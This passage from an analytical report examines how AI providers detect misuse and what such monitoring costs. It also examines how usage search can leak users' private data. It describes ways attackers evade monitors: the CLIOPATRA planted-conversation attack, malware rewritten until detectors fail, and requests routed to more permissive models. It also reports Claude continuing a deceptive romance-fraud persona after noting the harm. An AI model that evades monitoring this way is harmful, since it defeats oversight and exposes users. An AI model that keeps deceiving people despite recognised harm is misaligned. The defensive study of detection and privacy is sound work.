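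### The study of 832 banned accounts

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analyzes 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Automated safeguards and human investigators both helped find them, but the paper doesn't report how much each contributed. The study excluded banned accounts that lacked enough detail for the researchers to match the users' actions to MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalog of attackers' techniques.

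About two-thirds of the users had sought help developing malware. Only 54, or 6.5%, had used AI for lateral movement, spreading from one computer to others inside a network. The researchers gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100 by adding points for the user's threat profile, the model's contribution and the actual or potential harm. The share of accounts scoring medium or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second.

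The researchers think this suggests that AI is helping attackers do more, but acknowledge that better detection may have contributed. The way they selected accounts could also have contributed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Anthropic bans 1,000 accounts in each half of the year, of which 300 are medium-risk or higher. In the first half, it has enough detail on 40% of each group, so the study includes 120 riskier accounts and 280 others, and the riskier share is 30%. In the second half, investigators concentrate on serious cases. They have enough detail on 80% of the riskier accounts but only 30% of the others, so the study includes 240 riskier accounts and 210 others. The riskier share rises to 53%, although the banned accounts are no riskier than before.

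Some evidence suggests a real change. Users increasingly asked for help with things that an attacker does only after breaking in, such as listing the accounts on a network. But investigators would also have found more of these requests if they had become better at spotting serious attacks.

The study is poorly suited to counting new kinds of misuse. All 13,873 recorded actions fitted a category in ATT&CK, which isn't surprising because the researchers had chosen accounts they could match to it. The catalog has no category for an AI agent that plans and carries out an attack largely by itself. In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed a suspected state-sponsored espionage campaign centered on such an agent. The campaign got the maximum score of 100 but used only 30 techniques, fewer than several low-risk users did. It stood out because the agent connected the stages of the attack and decided what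 to do next. Guru and colleagues could describe this behavior but couldn't count it with the existing categories, just as a vaccine study can't count a disease that has no diagnostic code.

### How much of the misuse was new?

In October 2025, OpenAI reported that it had found no new tactics in the cyber operations it disrupted. Attackers used ChatGPT to write phishing emails and fix code, and scammers mostly used it to translate and write messages. Both groups were doing what they had done before, but faster. A month later, Anthropic disclosed the espionage campaign. OpenAI may have been right about its own users, but its finding could not show whether attackers were using new tactics on a competitor's platform.

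By September 2026, Anthropic was finding that every class of attacker it investigated, from state agencies to lone activists, worked in the same way. In most of the cyber operations in its report, AI carried out or coordinated parts of the attack. One Russian espionage group had agents check whether security products could detect its malware and, if so, rewrite it until they couldn't. A criminal attacked about 30 AI companies in roughly four days by repeating a method that had worked once. People still chose the targets and reviewed the results.

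Anthropic also says that none of these operations depended on an entirely new technique. The attackers used stolen passwords, unpatched devices and phishing. The activist in the table did exploit a previously undocumented flaw in WordPress, a common program for running websites, but attackers have always looked for such flaws. According to the company, attacks have become easier because AI models now do work that used to take a team of skilled people, so one person can attack dozens of victims at once. Some break-ins took only two or three hours.

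A familiar crime can still be new misuse to a provider that has no detector for the way criminals are using its model. For example, the operator of the dating apps ran more than 4,700 AI personas that pretended to be human, used some real people for video calls, and charged users for messages. Romance fraud is old, and Anthropic had reported a smaller case in 2025. But the instructions given to Claude looked like those of an ordinary companion app, and nothing inside a conversation revealed the payments or the deception, so a classifier that read one conversation at a time would have had little to find. In a few conversations, Claude's reasoning mentioned the harm, but Claude carried on in character.

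OpenAI's later reports also describe mostly familiar activity. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) covers two groups of accounts that probably originated in China. OpenAI considered only one tactic apparently novel: the operators posed as Chinese immigrants in the United States and urged a YouTuber to encourage a former Chinese police officer to criticize the country. The posts in both campaigns got little or no attention. *OpenAI bans Russian ChatGPT accounts used to spread pro-Kremlin content* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that in August 2026 OpenAI banned Russian accounts that promoted a dubious think tank. The same month, OpenAI banned accounts in the Cambodian city of Poipet that ran romance, investment and fake-police scams, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI says it stopped an Asian scam campaign hijacking ChatGPT*.

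The reports could understate or overstate how much misuse is new. Familiar schemes are easier for detectors and investigators to recognize, so truly new ones are probably underrepresented. But Anthropic chose its cases because they were the most notable and novel it had found, so its ordinary cases are presumably even more familiar.

### Why the reports don't give a detection rate

To calculate sensitivity, a provider needs to know how many cases it missed. The threat reports don't give that number or the total number of cases found. For example, OpenAI disrupted and reported more than 40 networks between February 2024 and October 2025. A higher count might have meant that there was more misuse, that OpenAI had hired more investigators, or that it had written up more of their work.

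OpenAI estimates that people use ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as scammers use it to run them. It also says people use ChatGPT to identify and avoid scams millions of times a month. These figures imply that scammers use it at least several hundred thousand times a month. OpenAI doesn't explain how it made its estimate. If it counted only scams its systems had recognized, the true number of uses by scammers would be higher.

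Anthropic came closer to a survey when it searched 30 days of activity that it had linked to "adversarial state institutions" and found about 35 separate biology research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, and some could have had harmful uses. This was active surveillance in the public health sense, with a defined group and period. If Anthropic had said how many of the worrying efforts it already knew about, readers could have roughly estimated the sensitivity of its usual methods. The estimate would still have left out researchers who hid their affiliation well enough to escape the search.

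### What one provider can't see

A provider that found all the misuse on its own platform would still miss much of the total. Attackers can run open-weight models on their own computers, and a provider may learn about this only if they happen to reveal it on its platform. In October 2025, ChatGPT refused to help a user linked to Chinese law enforcement plan a campaign to discredit the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi. About two weeks later, the user asked it to polish a status report, which suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without ChatGPT. According to OpenAI, the user's other documents described hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts and locally run Chinese models.

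Closing an account may also come too late. A consultant in Mali used Claude to build a surveillance system covering about 25 million SIM cards for the state intelligence service. The finished system runs on local models, so Anthropic's ban stopped the consultant's work with Claude but not the surveillance.

Resold access makes it hard to tell how many people are using an account. Anthropic investigated one account that had exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude in a few days. It belonged to a reseller with more than a dozen unrelated customers, one of whom had used Claude to write a grant application for research on relatives of the smallpox virus. An investigator who assumed the account had one user would have seen a confusing mixture of interests. The platform for virus researchers also used a zero-data-retention service to hide its conversations.

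Some operations use several models. The dating apps used Claude for the automated conversations, another company's model to give the human workers suggested replies, and a third model to make pictures. After its accounts were closed, the virus researchers' platform began sending sensitive biology questions to more permissive models. Its developers wrote a test to check that no question Claude would normally refuse reached it. Anthropic would then see fewer blocked requests, even though the research continued on other models.

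Even an influence operation that spreads widely may use AI mainly for paperwork. In October 2026 OpenAI reported on Russian operatives who ran a fake research center in Latin America. It rated the operation Category 5 on the Breakout Scale, which measures how far a campaign spreads, from 1 to 6. That was the highest rating of any operation OpenAI had disrupted, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). The operatives mainly used ChatGPT to write reports for a superior, and OpenAI mostly didn't see them using it to write propaganda. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, adds that much of the center's published material seems to have been written by local employees, who apparently didn't know they were working for Russians. A search for political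 propaganda could easily have missed the operation.

Providers can partly make up for these blind spots by sharing information. For example, a tip from OpenAI led Anthropic to an influence operation in Kenya. But they can't share records of how people use models on their own computers.

### How a provider could measure its sensitivity

A provider could use at least three methods to measure how much misuse it detects on its own platform. Each has a bias that would tend to make detection look better than it is.

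One way to estimate the share of new misuse that a provider detects is to plant test cases. People outside the detection team would invent schemes and run them through ordinary accounts, with safeguards to prevent real harm. The investigators wouldn't know which accounts were tests. If they found 12 of 20 planted schemes, the estimated sensitivity would be 60%, with a 95% confidence interval from 36% to 81%. The provider would need many more schemes for a precise estimate.

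Planted cases are especially useful for measuring detection lag, because the provider knows exactly when each scheme began. The median lag has to include the schemes that nobody found, because leaving them out can make detection look much faster than it was. Suppose a provider plants 20 schemes in a 60-day test, and investigators find 12 of them after a median of 15 days. The median for all 20 is the time by which investigators had found half of them, which might be 40 days.

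The main bias is that testers can plant only the schemes they can imagine. If they and the investigators read the same threat reports, the test will mostly measure how well the provider finds known misuse. A provider could reduce this bias by asking fraud investigators, former criminals or specialists in other fields to design the schemes, and by telling them nothing about its detectors.

Another way to estimate the sensitivity of a provider's search is to compare its results with those of an independent detection method, as epidemiologists do with lists of patients in capture-recapture studies. If outsiders report 25 operations in a year and the provider's search had already found 10 of them, its estimated sensitivity is 10/25, or 40%.

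This estimate is too high if both methods tend to find the same large or careless operations. Suppose there are 100 large operations and 400 small ones. The provider's search finds 60% of the large ones and 10% of the small ones, or 100 of the 500, so its true sensitivity is 20%. Outsiders report 20% of the large operations and 1% of the small ones, or 24 in total. On average, the search would also find 12.4 of those 24, so its sensitivity would appear to be about 52%. Analyzing large and small operations separately would help, but the provider would learn little about small operations from only four reports.

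The provider would also have to keep the methods separate. After the tip about the Central African Republic, Anthropic built automated detectors for similar operations, so anything those detectors found later wouldn't be independent of the tip. Published cases can't replace a proper comparison either. Anthropic apparently hadn't found the operations in the Central African Republic and Kenya before receiving tips, but this doesn't mean its own search had a sensitivity of zero. A tip about an account that Anthropic had already closed wouldn't have started an investigation, so the report would probably not have mentioned it.

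The provider could also compare victims' reports with its logs. Suppose the police collect 1,000 fraudulent messages and the provider finds that its model wrote 50 of them. If it had already flagged the accounts behind 15 of the 50, its estimated sensitivity to this kind of fraud would be 30%. The logs would also show when each account started, which would give the detection lag. Such matching is feasible when people post a model's words unchanged. For example, a Russian user generated seven tweets from one prompt, and OpenAI traced six of them to six different accounts on X.

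Matching works less well when people edit the text. Several operations in OpenAI's reports removed long dashes, or asked ChatGPT to leave them out, to hide their use of AI. People who disguise their messages more thoroughly are probably also better at evading detectors, so leaving out the messages that can't be matched would make sensitivity look too high. The provider may also delete the relevant logs before a victim complains, especially if it keeps them for only 30 days.

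The biggest limitation of victims' reports is that victims have to know something happened to them. Someone who loses money in a romance scam may eventually go to the police, but a dissident under surveillance may never find out. The reports would therefore cover mostly fraud and very little espionage or weapons research. Unlike planted tests, though, they can reveal a scheme that neither the provider nor its testers had thought of.

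## What does a more sensitive search cost in money and staff?

At current prices, a small model can read ten million short conversations for about $4,000. Checking the conversations it flags costs far more, unless a second automated screen first removes nearly all the false alarms. Looking for novel misuse costs even more, because no one can tell the models or the staff exactly what to look for. Providers have published little about what they spend, so any budget must rest partly on guesses.

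### Why most alarms are false

Suppose users hold ten million conversations, of which 100 (one in 100,000) are harmful. A detector that catches 90% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest would produce 90 true alarms and about 10,000 false ones. Its positive predictive value, the share of alarms that are true, would be 90/10,090, or about 0.9%. Staff would have to read about 112 flagged conversations to find each harmful one.

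A second screen can remove most of the false alarms before anyone reads them. Suppose a larger model rereads the flagged conversations, keeps 90% of the true alarms and dismisses 99% of the false ones. That leaves 81 true alarms and about 100 false ones, a positive predictive value of about 45%. The second screen also dismisses nine real cases, which lowers overall sensitivity to 81% (0.9 × 0.9).

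The effect of adding screens is easier to see with odds. Before any screening, the odds that a conversation is harmful are about 1 to 100,000. Each screen multiplies those odds by the share of harmful conversations it passes on, divided by the share of harmless ones it passes on. That is 0.9/0.001 = 900 for the first screen and 0.9/0.01 = 90 for the second:

1/100,000 × 900 × 90 = 0.81

Odds of 0.81 to 1 are a probability of 0.81/1.81, or 45%. A third screen as good as the second would raise that probability to almost 99%, but it would miss another eight real cases and lower sensitivity to 73%.

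This assumes that the second model is good at spotting the first one's mistakes. Two models with similar training may flag the same harmless things. If the second screen dismissed only 90% of the false alarms, about 1,000 would remain and the positive predictive value would be 7.5%.

### Why novel misuse costs more to check

The figures above apply to a known kind of misuse, for which developers can train a detector and give reviewers a case definition. For novel misuse, a provider might ask a model to flag anything that looks suspicious. Suppose all 100 harmful conversations belong to one new scheme, and the first screen catches half of them and flags 1% of everything else. The second screen then keeps 70% of the true alarms and dismisses 90% of the false ones. Staff would have to review 35 true alarms mixed with about 10,000 false ones.

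Each alarm also takes longer to check without a case definition, because the reviewer has no criteria to compare the conversation with. The reviewer has to work out what the user was trying to do and whether it was harmful, perhaps by looking at the account's other activity. At half an hour each, the alarms would take about 5,000 hours to check, or three people's work for a year. The 181 alarms in the earlier example would take 30 hours at ten minutes each.

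The provider doesn't have to check every alarm, because a few recognized cases are enough to reveal the scheme. Checking a random 1,000 alarms would take staff about 500 hours and have a 97% chance of including at least one from the scheme. But if reviewers recognized only one in five of the scheme's conversations as harmful, the chance of discovering it would fall to about 51%. Training reviewers to recognize odd cases could help more than giving them more alarms to read.

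### An illustrative budget

Haiku 5.5, a small model that Anthropic released in October 2026, is a natural choice for the first screen. According to Anthropic's *Claude Haiku 5.5*, it is meant for high-volume work such as classification, and prices start at $0.10 per million input tokens and $0.50 per million output tokens. OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna costs the same, according to Willison's *Introducing Claude Haiku 5.5* (2026).

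In their cost estimate, Tamkin and colleagues assumed 1,000 tokens per conversation, plus 300 for the instructions and 100 for the model's answer. Haiku 5.5 splits the same text into about 30% more tokens than its predecessor, and users can't turn off its reasoning, which adds to the output. With both changes, each conversation takes roughly 1,700 tokens of input and 400 of output, which costs $0.00037.

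For the second screen, suppose that Sonnet 5.5, a larger model, reads each flagged conversation and some of the account's other activity. Anthropic's *Pricing* lists it at $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, so 10,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens would cost three cents. Suppose also that staff spend ten minutes on each alarm at $60 an hour, including overheads, or $10 per alarm. The table applies these figures to the ten million conversations with a known kind of misuse.

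| Design | Computing | Staff | Total | Real cases found | Cost per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small model reads everything, staff check every alarm | $3,700 | $100,900 | $104,600 | 90 | $1,160 |
| The same for a random sample of 250,000 | $90 | $2,520 | $2,610 | 2.3 | $1,160 |
| Small model reads everything, larger model screens the alarms, staff check the rest | $4,000 | $1,800 | $5,800 | 81 | $72 |
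| The same for a random sample of 250,000 | $100 | $45 | $145 | 2.0 | $72 |

The second screen costs about $300 and saves roughly $99,000 of staff time, but it misses nine cases. Sampling lowers the total cost of the search but not the cost of finding each case, so it is useful when the provider mainly wants to know whether a kind of misuse is happening. The cheapest design in the table has an 87% chance of finding at least one of the 100 cases, but only because the provider already has a detector for them.

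Using a larger model for the first screen would cost much more. Sonnet 5.5 would cost about $74,000 to read all ten million conversations. Prices also vary widely among small models. Gemini 3.8 Flash would cost about $28,000 for the first screen at the rate in Google Cloud's *Agent Platform Pricing*, and that rate doubles in January 2027. Having staff read the conversations without a model would cost $10 million, even at one minute each.

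A provider probably pays less than its published prices to run its own models, but computers used to search for misuse can't serve customers at the same time. Anthropic also charges half price for batches of work that can wait, which suits a search of past conversations but not a monitor that has to stop an attack in progress.

### Which assumptions matter most

The next table changes one assumption at a time in the design with two screens.

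| Change | Total | Cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| None | $5,800 | $72 |
| Harmful conversations are ten times rarer | $5,100 | $630 |
| Second screen dismisses 90% of false alarms instead of 99% | $14,800 | $180 |
| Staff spend an hour on each alarm instead of ten minutes | $14,900 | $180 |
| The average conversation has about 80,000 tokens | $86,000 | $1,060 |

Length has the largest effect on the total cost. A chat about a recipe might have 1,000 tokens, but an AI agent working on a computer can produce hundreds of thousands. Haiku 5.5 also costs five times as much per token above 100,000 tokens, according to Willison, so a session of 300,000 tokens could cost up to 15 cents to read, and ten million of them up to $1.5 million. A provider with many such sessions would have good reason to sample them or have the model read only selected parts, though either approach would miss some cases.

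The cost per case in these tables is an average, and each additional case can cost far more. Suppose the provider loosens the first screen so that it catches 95% of harmful conversations instead of 90%, but wrongly flags 1% of the others instead of 0.1%. After the second screen, staff receive an average of 85.5 true alarms instead of 81, and 1,000 false ones instead of 100. The total cost rises from $5,800 to about $17,600, so the 4.5 additional cases cost about $2,600 each, 36 times the original average.

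### What providers have published about costs

Tamkin and colleagues estimated in 2024 that sorting 100,000 conversations with Anthropic Insights would cost $48.81, including $45 for summarizing them. This is the clearest published figure for the computing cost of an open-ended search, but it leaves out the cost of having people review the results. If each group held 100 conversations, an analyst who spent a minute on each of the 1,000 groups would need nearly 17 hours. At $60 an hour, that would cost about $1,000, or about 20 times as much as the computing. Skipping groups that seem harmless would save time but could miss some misuse.

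Brown and colleagues report delays but no dollar costs for their stateful monitor. The added delay was negligible for most requests, but an ordinary monitor still has to score every request first, so the short delay doesn't show that the system is cheap to run. The computation needed to compare a request with earlier activity grows roughly in line with the number of clusters, whereas re-sorting all the sessions for each request would take about four times as much computation whenever the number of sessions doubled.

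Testing such a system also takes staff time. The six people who tried to defeat the monitor launched more than 100,000 attacks in 2,985 sessions over two months. If they worked on it full time, the testing took one person-year. A provider would have to repeat at least some of this work as attackers changed their methods.

Anthropic described its 2026 pilot with outside researchers as slow by an AI lab's standards and resource-intensive, but gave no figures for money or staff. The pilot wasn't a search for misuse, and some of the work was reviewing data for legal and privacy problems before sharing them with outsiders. A safety team wouldn't need all of that review, but it would still have to refine its questions, which can take weeks. Refining them costs about the same whether the search covers 250,000 conversations or ten million, so it makes up most of the cost of a small search.

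Providers publish little else about these costs. Public health at least has a few itemized budgets, such as Vermont's.

### What false alarms cost users

Users bear some of the cost of a more sensitive search, outside the provider's budget. If an alarm only sends a conversation to staff, the user loses some privacy but can keep working. If the provider automatically refuses every request that its first screen flags, it interrupts 10,000 innocent conversations. If each interruption wasted ten minutes of a user's time, worth $30 an hour, users would lose about $50,000, almost nine times what the whole two-stage search costs the provider.

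These losses fall mostly on people whose ordinary work looks suspicious. Anthropic had false alarms about résumés and security-related programming, and Tamkin and colleagues found the same problem with conversations about choosing profile pictures. If security questions made up 1% of the ten million conversations but half of the 10,000 false alarms, their false-alarm rate would be 5%, compared with 0.1% overall. If the errors were independent, a programmer who asked 20 such questions would have a 64% chance of triggering at least one false alarm, compared with about 1% for someone who had 20 conversations about other things.

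A provider's rules also affect how much legitimate work it refuses, even if the detector applies them perfectly. Brown and colleagues told their monitor to refuse the kind of hacking exercises used to test AI models. Students and security professionals practice on similar exercises, and Brown and colleagues say they aren't arguing that providers should refuse them. A real provider with the same rule would count those refusals as correct, so its false-alarm rate wouldn't include the lost work.

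A wrongful ban does more damage than a refused request. A person may lose access to months of work, and a company may have to shut down a product that depends on the model until somebody reviews the ban. Automatic bans based on groups of similar conversations would be especially risky. If a group contained 1,000 conversations, each from a different account, and 3% of them didn't belong there, as in Anthropic's checks, banning every account could remove about 30 people who had done something else.

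A provider could measure this harm by having different staff recheck a random sample of closed accounts. Counting successful appeals would underestimate it, because some innocent people would switch to another company's model instead of appealing.

### When the spending is worthwhile

A more sensitive search is worthwhile if the harm it prevents outweighs its cost to the provider and its burden on users. In the example above, the extra cases cost $2,600 each. That would be well worth paying to find a romance scam that could take someone's savings, but not to find a page of search-engine spam. Kentucky could make this calculation for hepatitis A because it knew roughly how many infections each report would prevent. Providers seldom know what happens after a conversation ends, so they have more difficulty estimating how much harm they would prevent.

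For novel misuse, the first recognized case is worth more than later ones because it lets the provider build a detector for the rest. Take the search for the new scheme, in which staff check 1,000 alarms. It would cost about $37,000, including $6,700 for computing, and have roughly a 50% chance of success. Suppose the scheme costs victims $100,000 a week, the search would reveal it six weeks before anyone reported it, and closing the accounts would prevent 30% of the losses because many of the fraudsters would move to another model. The expected benefit is

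0.5 × 6 × $100,000 × 0.3 = $90,000

That is more than twice the cost. But the provider has to pay for searches even when there is nothing to find. If only one search in five happened during such a scheme, the average benefit per search would be $18,000, about half the cost. Searching could still be worthwhile for misuse that might kill many people, such as research on making viruses more dangerous, even if it almost never found anything.

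While staff are checking false alarms, they can't follow up tips. New York's health department set its alarm threshold partly by how many investigations its staff could handle, and a provider could similarly rank its alarms and check as many as it has time for. The right number of staff is harder to decide, because the provider pays for them but most of the benefit goes to fraud victims and other people who aren't its customers. A provider that considered only its own profits would probably search too little.

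## Can usage be searched without exposing what individual users said?

A provider can study broad patterns of use with little risk to individual users, as long as it hides small groups. But new misuse starts in small groups, so a search that hides them will tend to find it late or miss it. So Anthropic runs two versions of Insights. One hides small groups from researchers, and the other shows them to a few safety staff. The published outside tests cover only the first version.

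### How Anthropic Insights hides individuals

The research version has four layers of protection, which Tamkin and colleagues describe:

1. The model that summarizes each conversation has instructions to leave out private details.
2. The tool discards any group with too few conversations or too few accounts.
3. The model that describes each group has instructions to leave out private details too.
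4. Another model, called the auditor, reads the descriptions and removes any that still contain private information.

The conversations and their summaries also stay in a restricted computing environment that only a few authorized staff can enter, and everyone else sees only the groups. The tool doesn't support analysis by location.

Tamkin and colleagues define private information broadly, to include anything that points to a small group, such as a village of 100 people or a business with 15 employees. The auditor scores text from 1 (identifies an individual) to 5 (identifies nobody). A score of 3 is enough to pass, even though the details narrow the possibilities to a few thousand people.

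The researchers had the auditor score the data at each stage for 5,000 conversations to see how much private information remained. About 10% of the raw conversations scored 1 or 2, as did about 1.5% of the summaries from the first layer. Nearly all the group descriptions scored 5, and the rest scored 4. At those rates, a study of 250,000 conversations would include about 25,000 with private information and produce about 3,750 summaries that still contained some, but all of these would stay inside the restricted environment.

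These results depend on the auditor, which is both the last layer of protection and the tool that measured the leaks. If it misses some kind of private information, that information will get through and won't be counted as a leak. The researchers tested it on 1,237 descriptions, about half of which contained invented private details such as names and addresses, and it classified 98% correctly. This is good evidence that it recognizes obvious identifiers, but weaker evidence that it recognizes details that identify a person only to someone who already knows them.

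### What the CLIOPATRA attack extracted

*CLIOPATRA* tested what such an acquaintance could learn. The researchers used a local copy of Insights rather than Anthropic's live system. They wrote 100 synthetic conversations describing a patient's age, gender, symptoms and disease, and mixed them with real chats from WildChat. The attacker tried to find out which of 47 diseases a target had.

The attack assumes that the attacker:

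- knows the target's age, gender and at least one symptom
- knows which models the tool uses and its minimum group size
- can create accounts and add conversations to the data
- can read the tool's published descriptions.

The attacker plants conversations that resemble the target's. If the minimum is 50, 49 planted conversations make a group too small to appear. When the target's conversation joins them, the group reaches 50 and the tool describes it. The planted text is also written to make the models name the target's disease in the description. If no disease appears, the attacker can decline to guess.

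The attack worked best when the copy of the tool ran on Qwen, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba. An attacker who knew one symptom named a disease for 65% of the targets and was right 98% of the time. With five symptoms, the attacker named a disease for 77% and was always right. But Anthropic had written the tool's instructions for Claude. With Claude models and one known symptom, the attacker named a disease for only 17% of targets, though every answer was right. A model using only the age, gender and symptom would have been right about 24% of the time for the same targets.

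| Models running the tool | Symptoms the attacker knew | Chats in the data | Targets for whom the attacker named a disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 1 | 1,000 | 65% |
| Qwen | 5 | 1,000 | 77% |
| Claude | 1 | 1,000 | 17% |
| Claude | 5 | 1,000 | 26% |
| Claude | 5 | 10,000 | 8% |
| Claude | 5 | 100,000 | 2% |

The attack gets weaker with more data because there are more groups. With an average of 50 chats per group, 1,000 chats make only about 20 groups, so the planted conversations have a good chance of landing in the same group as the target's. With 100,000 chats, there are about 2,000 groups. The perfect precision in the last row rests on just two correct answers out of 100 targets. The researchers argue that even a few certain exposures are a serious breach, since a privacy protection should work for everyone, not just the average user.

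Across the four model families tested, the attack extracted a disease from 163 groups, and the auditor flagged none of them. It gave more than half of them the top score of 5, on the grounds that the descriptions contained no names or places and that age and gender are common information. These scores are defensible on the auditor's own scale, because a stranger couldn't tell who the patient was, but the attacker already knows something about the patient.

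A human reviewer might not do much better. The researchers also made a version of the attack that disguised the disease as part of an ordinary topic. With Claude, only about 15% of the resulting descriptions mentioned the target's age, gender or symptoms, and the attack succeeded almost as often as the undisguised version.

The same weakness could help people who misuse a model. If planted text can control how Insights describes a group, a fraudster might be able to plant text that makes fraudulent conversations look like homework. *CLIOPATRA* didn't test this, but a safety team should, because such an attack would defeat the search even if it exposed no one's conversations.

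### What the Imperial College testers found

In 2026 Anthropic gave the group descriptions from its three outside studies to privacy specialists at Imperial College London before publishing them. The testers had two weeks, $1,000 in Claude credits and an offer of more if they needed it. Their task was to identify a user or cause any other harm Anthropic had listed, such as learning something sensitive about the members of a small congregation or exposing a company's unannounced plans.

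They reidentified nobody, but they linked one group to a popular open-source software project because the group's description repeated distinctive phrases from the software. Anthropic didn't count this as a privacy violation, since many unrelated people use the project. It still plans to raise its minimum group sizes and make the descriptions less likely to repeat such phrases.

This was a fairly demanding test of the published data, and the result is reassuring. Anthropic's staff had already reviewed every description by hand for privacy problems, so the test covered the whole process, not just the software. But the conversations dated from April and May and Insights had already grouped them, so the testers could study the output for clues but couldn't plant anything. *CLIOPATRA* and the Imperial audit tested different attacks, so they don't contradict each other.

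### Could an attacker plant enough conversations?

Anthropic thinks planting conversations is possible, but that the effort would be "far out of proportion to the reward". It publishes the dates of a study only afterwards, so an outsider wouldn't know when to plant them or what question the researchers were asking. The planted conversations would also have to be picked in the random sample, be grouped together, and get past the auditor and the staff.

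*CLIOPATRA* replies that the outside studies have changed who might attack. A researcher who helped design a study, or an acquaintance of that researcher, could know the question in advance. Anthropic had considered outsiders who plant conversations and researchers who ask malicious questions, but not someone who plants conversations knowing what the researchers will ask. *CLIOPATRA* also notes that Anthropic's threat report describes automated use on an enormous scale. According to Anthropic, Alibaba's campaign to copy Claude's abilities peaked at nearly three million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts.

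If a study samples one conversation in 400, as in the earlier fraud example, an attacker would have to plant roughly 20,000 conversations to get 49 into the sample. That is a lot for a jealous ex-partner but very little compared with Alibaba's campaign. The attacker would also need personal accounts, because the studies excluded business customers.

The attacker can't control whether the target's own conversation is in the sample, and the chance of that is only one in 400. Even if the attack worked 2% of the time when it was, as it did with 100,000 chats, the overall chance of success would be about one in 20,000. The chance would be higher for somebody who discussed the same illness in dozens of conversations, and an attacker who didn't care whom they exposed could try thousands of targets. So Anthropic is probably right that the attack is a poor way to learn about one particular person,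 but mainly because of the sampling, since the number of conversations needed wouldn't stop a well-funded attacker.

A provider could make the attack even harder by sampling only conversations that took place before the researchers wrote their questions. Anthropic began working with its partners in February 2026 and sampled conversations from that April and May, so a dishonest partner would have had time to prepare.

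The privacy specialist Damien Desfontaines argues in *Research highlight* that Anthropic should have dealt with such attacks from the start, because researchers have known for decades that minimum group sizes fail when an attacker can add records. He also notes that differential privacy, a stronger protection, may not have been necessary while Anthropic kept the results to itself. That reasoning doesn't apply to the data Anthropic released in August 2026.

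### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much any one record can affect a published result. A method with this property adds random noise, so that the result would have been nearly as likely if the record had been missing. For any possible result and any one conversation, the rule is

probability with the conversation ≤ e^ε × probability without it + δ

and the same must hold with "with" and "without" swapped. The number ε (epsilon) sets the strength of the protection, and a smaller ε is stricter. The number δ (delta) is a very small allowance for cases in which the limit fails.

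For example, suppose a reader thinks there is a 1% chance that a particular conversation is in the data. If we ignore δ, reading the published result can multiply the odds by at most e^ε. If ε is 1, the reader's estimate can rise from 1% to at most 2.7%. If ε is 5, it can rise to 60%. The limit holds whatever else the reader knows, even if they know every other conversation in the data, which is its main advantage over a minimum group size.

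Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *URANIA*, applied this to summaries of chats. Their system works as follows:

1. A model summarizes each conversation, and software converts the summary into an embedding, much as in Insights.
2. A noisy version of k-means chooses the centers of the groups, so that no single conversation can move them much. Each conversation then joins the nearest center.
3. The system adds noise to the size of each group and drops the groups that seem too small.
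4. A model reads a sample of the summaries in each group and picks up to five keywords for each from a fixed list of about 200. The system counts the keywords, adds noise to the counts and keeps the most common ones.
5. A model writes a description of the group from those keywords alone.

The model in the last step receives no conversations or summaries, so planted instructions can't reach it directly. The privacy guarantee comes from the noise and doesn't depend on any model following its instructions.

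This guarantee makes the results less detailed. Liu and colleagues ran Urania on a public collection of chats and compared it with a simplified copy of Insights that had no such guarantee. The table shows the share of the copy's topics that Urania also found. The total ε is the sum of the amounts used for choosing groups, measuring their size, counting keywords and building the keyword list. The last column applies the formula above to a 1% suspicion.

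| Total ε | Topics that Urania kept | Highest level a 1% suspicion could reach |
|---|---|---|
| No noise | 91% | 100% |
| 17 | 72% | Over 99.99% |
| 14 | 46% | Over 99.99% |
| 8 | 27% | 97% |
| 5 | 8% | 60% |

None of these settings is attractive. At 17 the formal guarantee is almost meaningless. At 5 the system loses more than 90% of topics, and someone who starts with a 1% suspicion could still end up thinking it probably true. The number of groups fell from about 3,700 to 300 between those two settings, mainly because the noisy k-means put many centers where there were few or no conversations. Liu and colleagues think better clustering methods might lose less.

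The surviving descriptions were also vaguer. When a user asked whether the assistant spoke Russian, the ordinary system put the chat under Russian language support, while Urania put it under "AI-Powered Applications and Open Source Technology". Models used as judges chose Urania's descriptions 62% to 70% of the time, but Liu and colleagues suspect that people would be more likely than the models to notice the missing detail.

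A weak guarantee can protect better in practice than the formula suggests, because the formula describes the worst case. *CLIOPATRA* tested an attack on a version of Urania that ran on Claude models. The attacker's answers were right 48% of the time with ε at 25 and 65% of the time with ε at 50, compared with 100% against the copy of Insights. The noise sometimes put a random disease in the description, so the attacker could no longer trust it.

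Urania also protects individual conversations rather than whole users. The protection weakens with each conversation a user has in the data, so for somebody with ten conversations, an ε of 1 becomes an ε of 10. Protecting all of a user's conversations together would require more noise, and Liu and colleagues leave that problem open.

### Why hiding small groups hides new misuse

The formula for differential privacy can also be read as a limit on detection. Suppose that an analyst has some rule for raising an alarm after reading the published results, and that a new scheme accounts for g of the conversations. Ignoring δ again,

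chance of an alarm with the scheme ≤ e^(gε) × chance of an alarm without it

The left side is the search's sensitivity to the scheme, and the last term is its false-alarm rate. If ε is 0.1, the scheme consists of five conversations and the analyst accepts a 1% chance of a false alarm, the chance of detecting the scheme is at most 1.6%. The guarantee imposes this limit on any method of analysis.

For a scheme with 50 conversations, the same calculation gives a ceiling above 100%, which is no limit. With ε at 1, even a scheme with five conversations could in theory be found. So new misuse can still be found under differential privacy, but a stricter setting hides larger groups. Urania loses much more than the formula requires.

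Its keyword list is a more basic obstacle, because a new scheme's most telling words probably won't be among 200 keywords chosen to cover common topics. Even if one of them is, the strictest setting in the table typically shifts each keyword count by about seven in either direction, which would hide a word that appeared in five conversations.

Minimum group sizes cause a simpler delay. Suppose a scheme produces 100 conversations in its first week, and the number doubles every week. Suppose also that the provider samples one conversation in 400 each week and the tool puts all of the scheme's conversations in one group.

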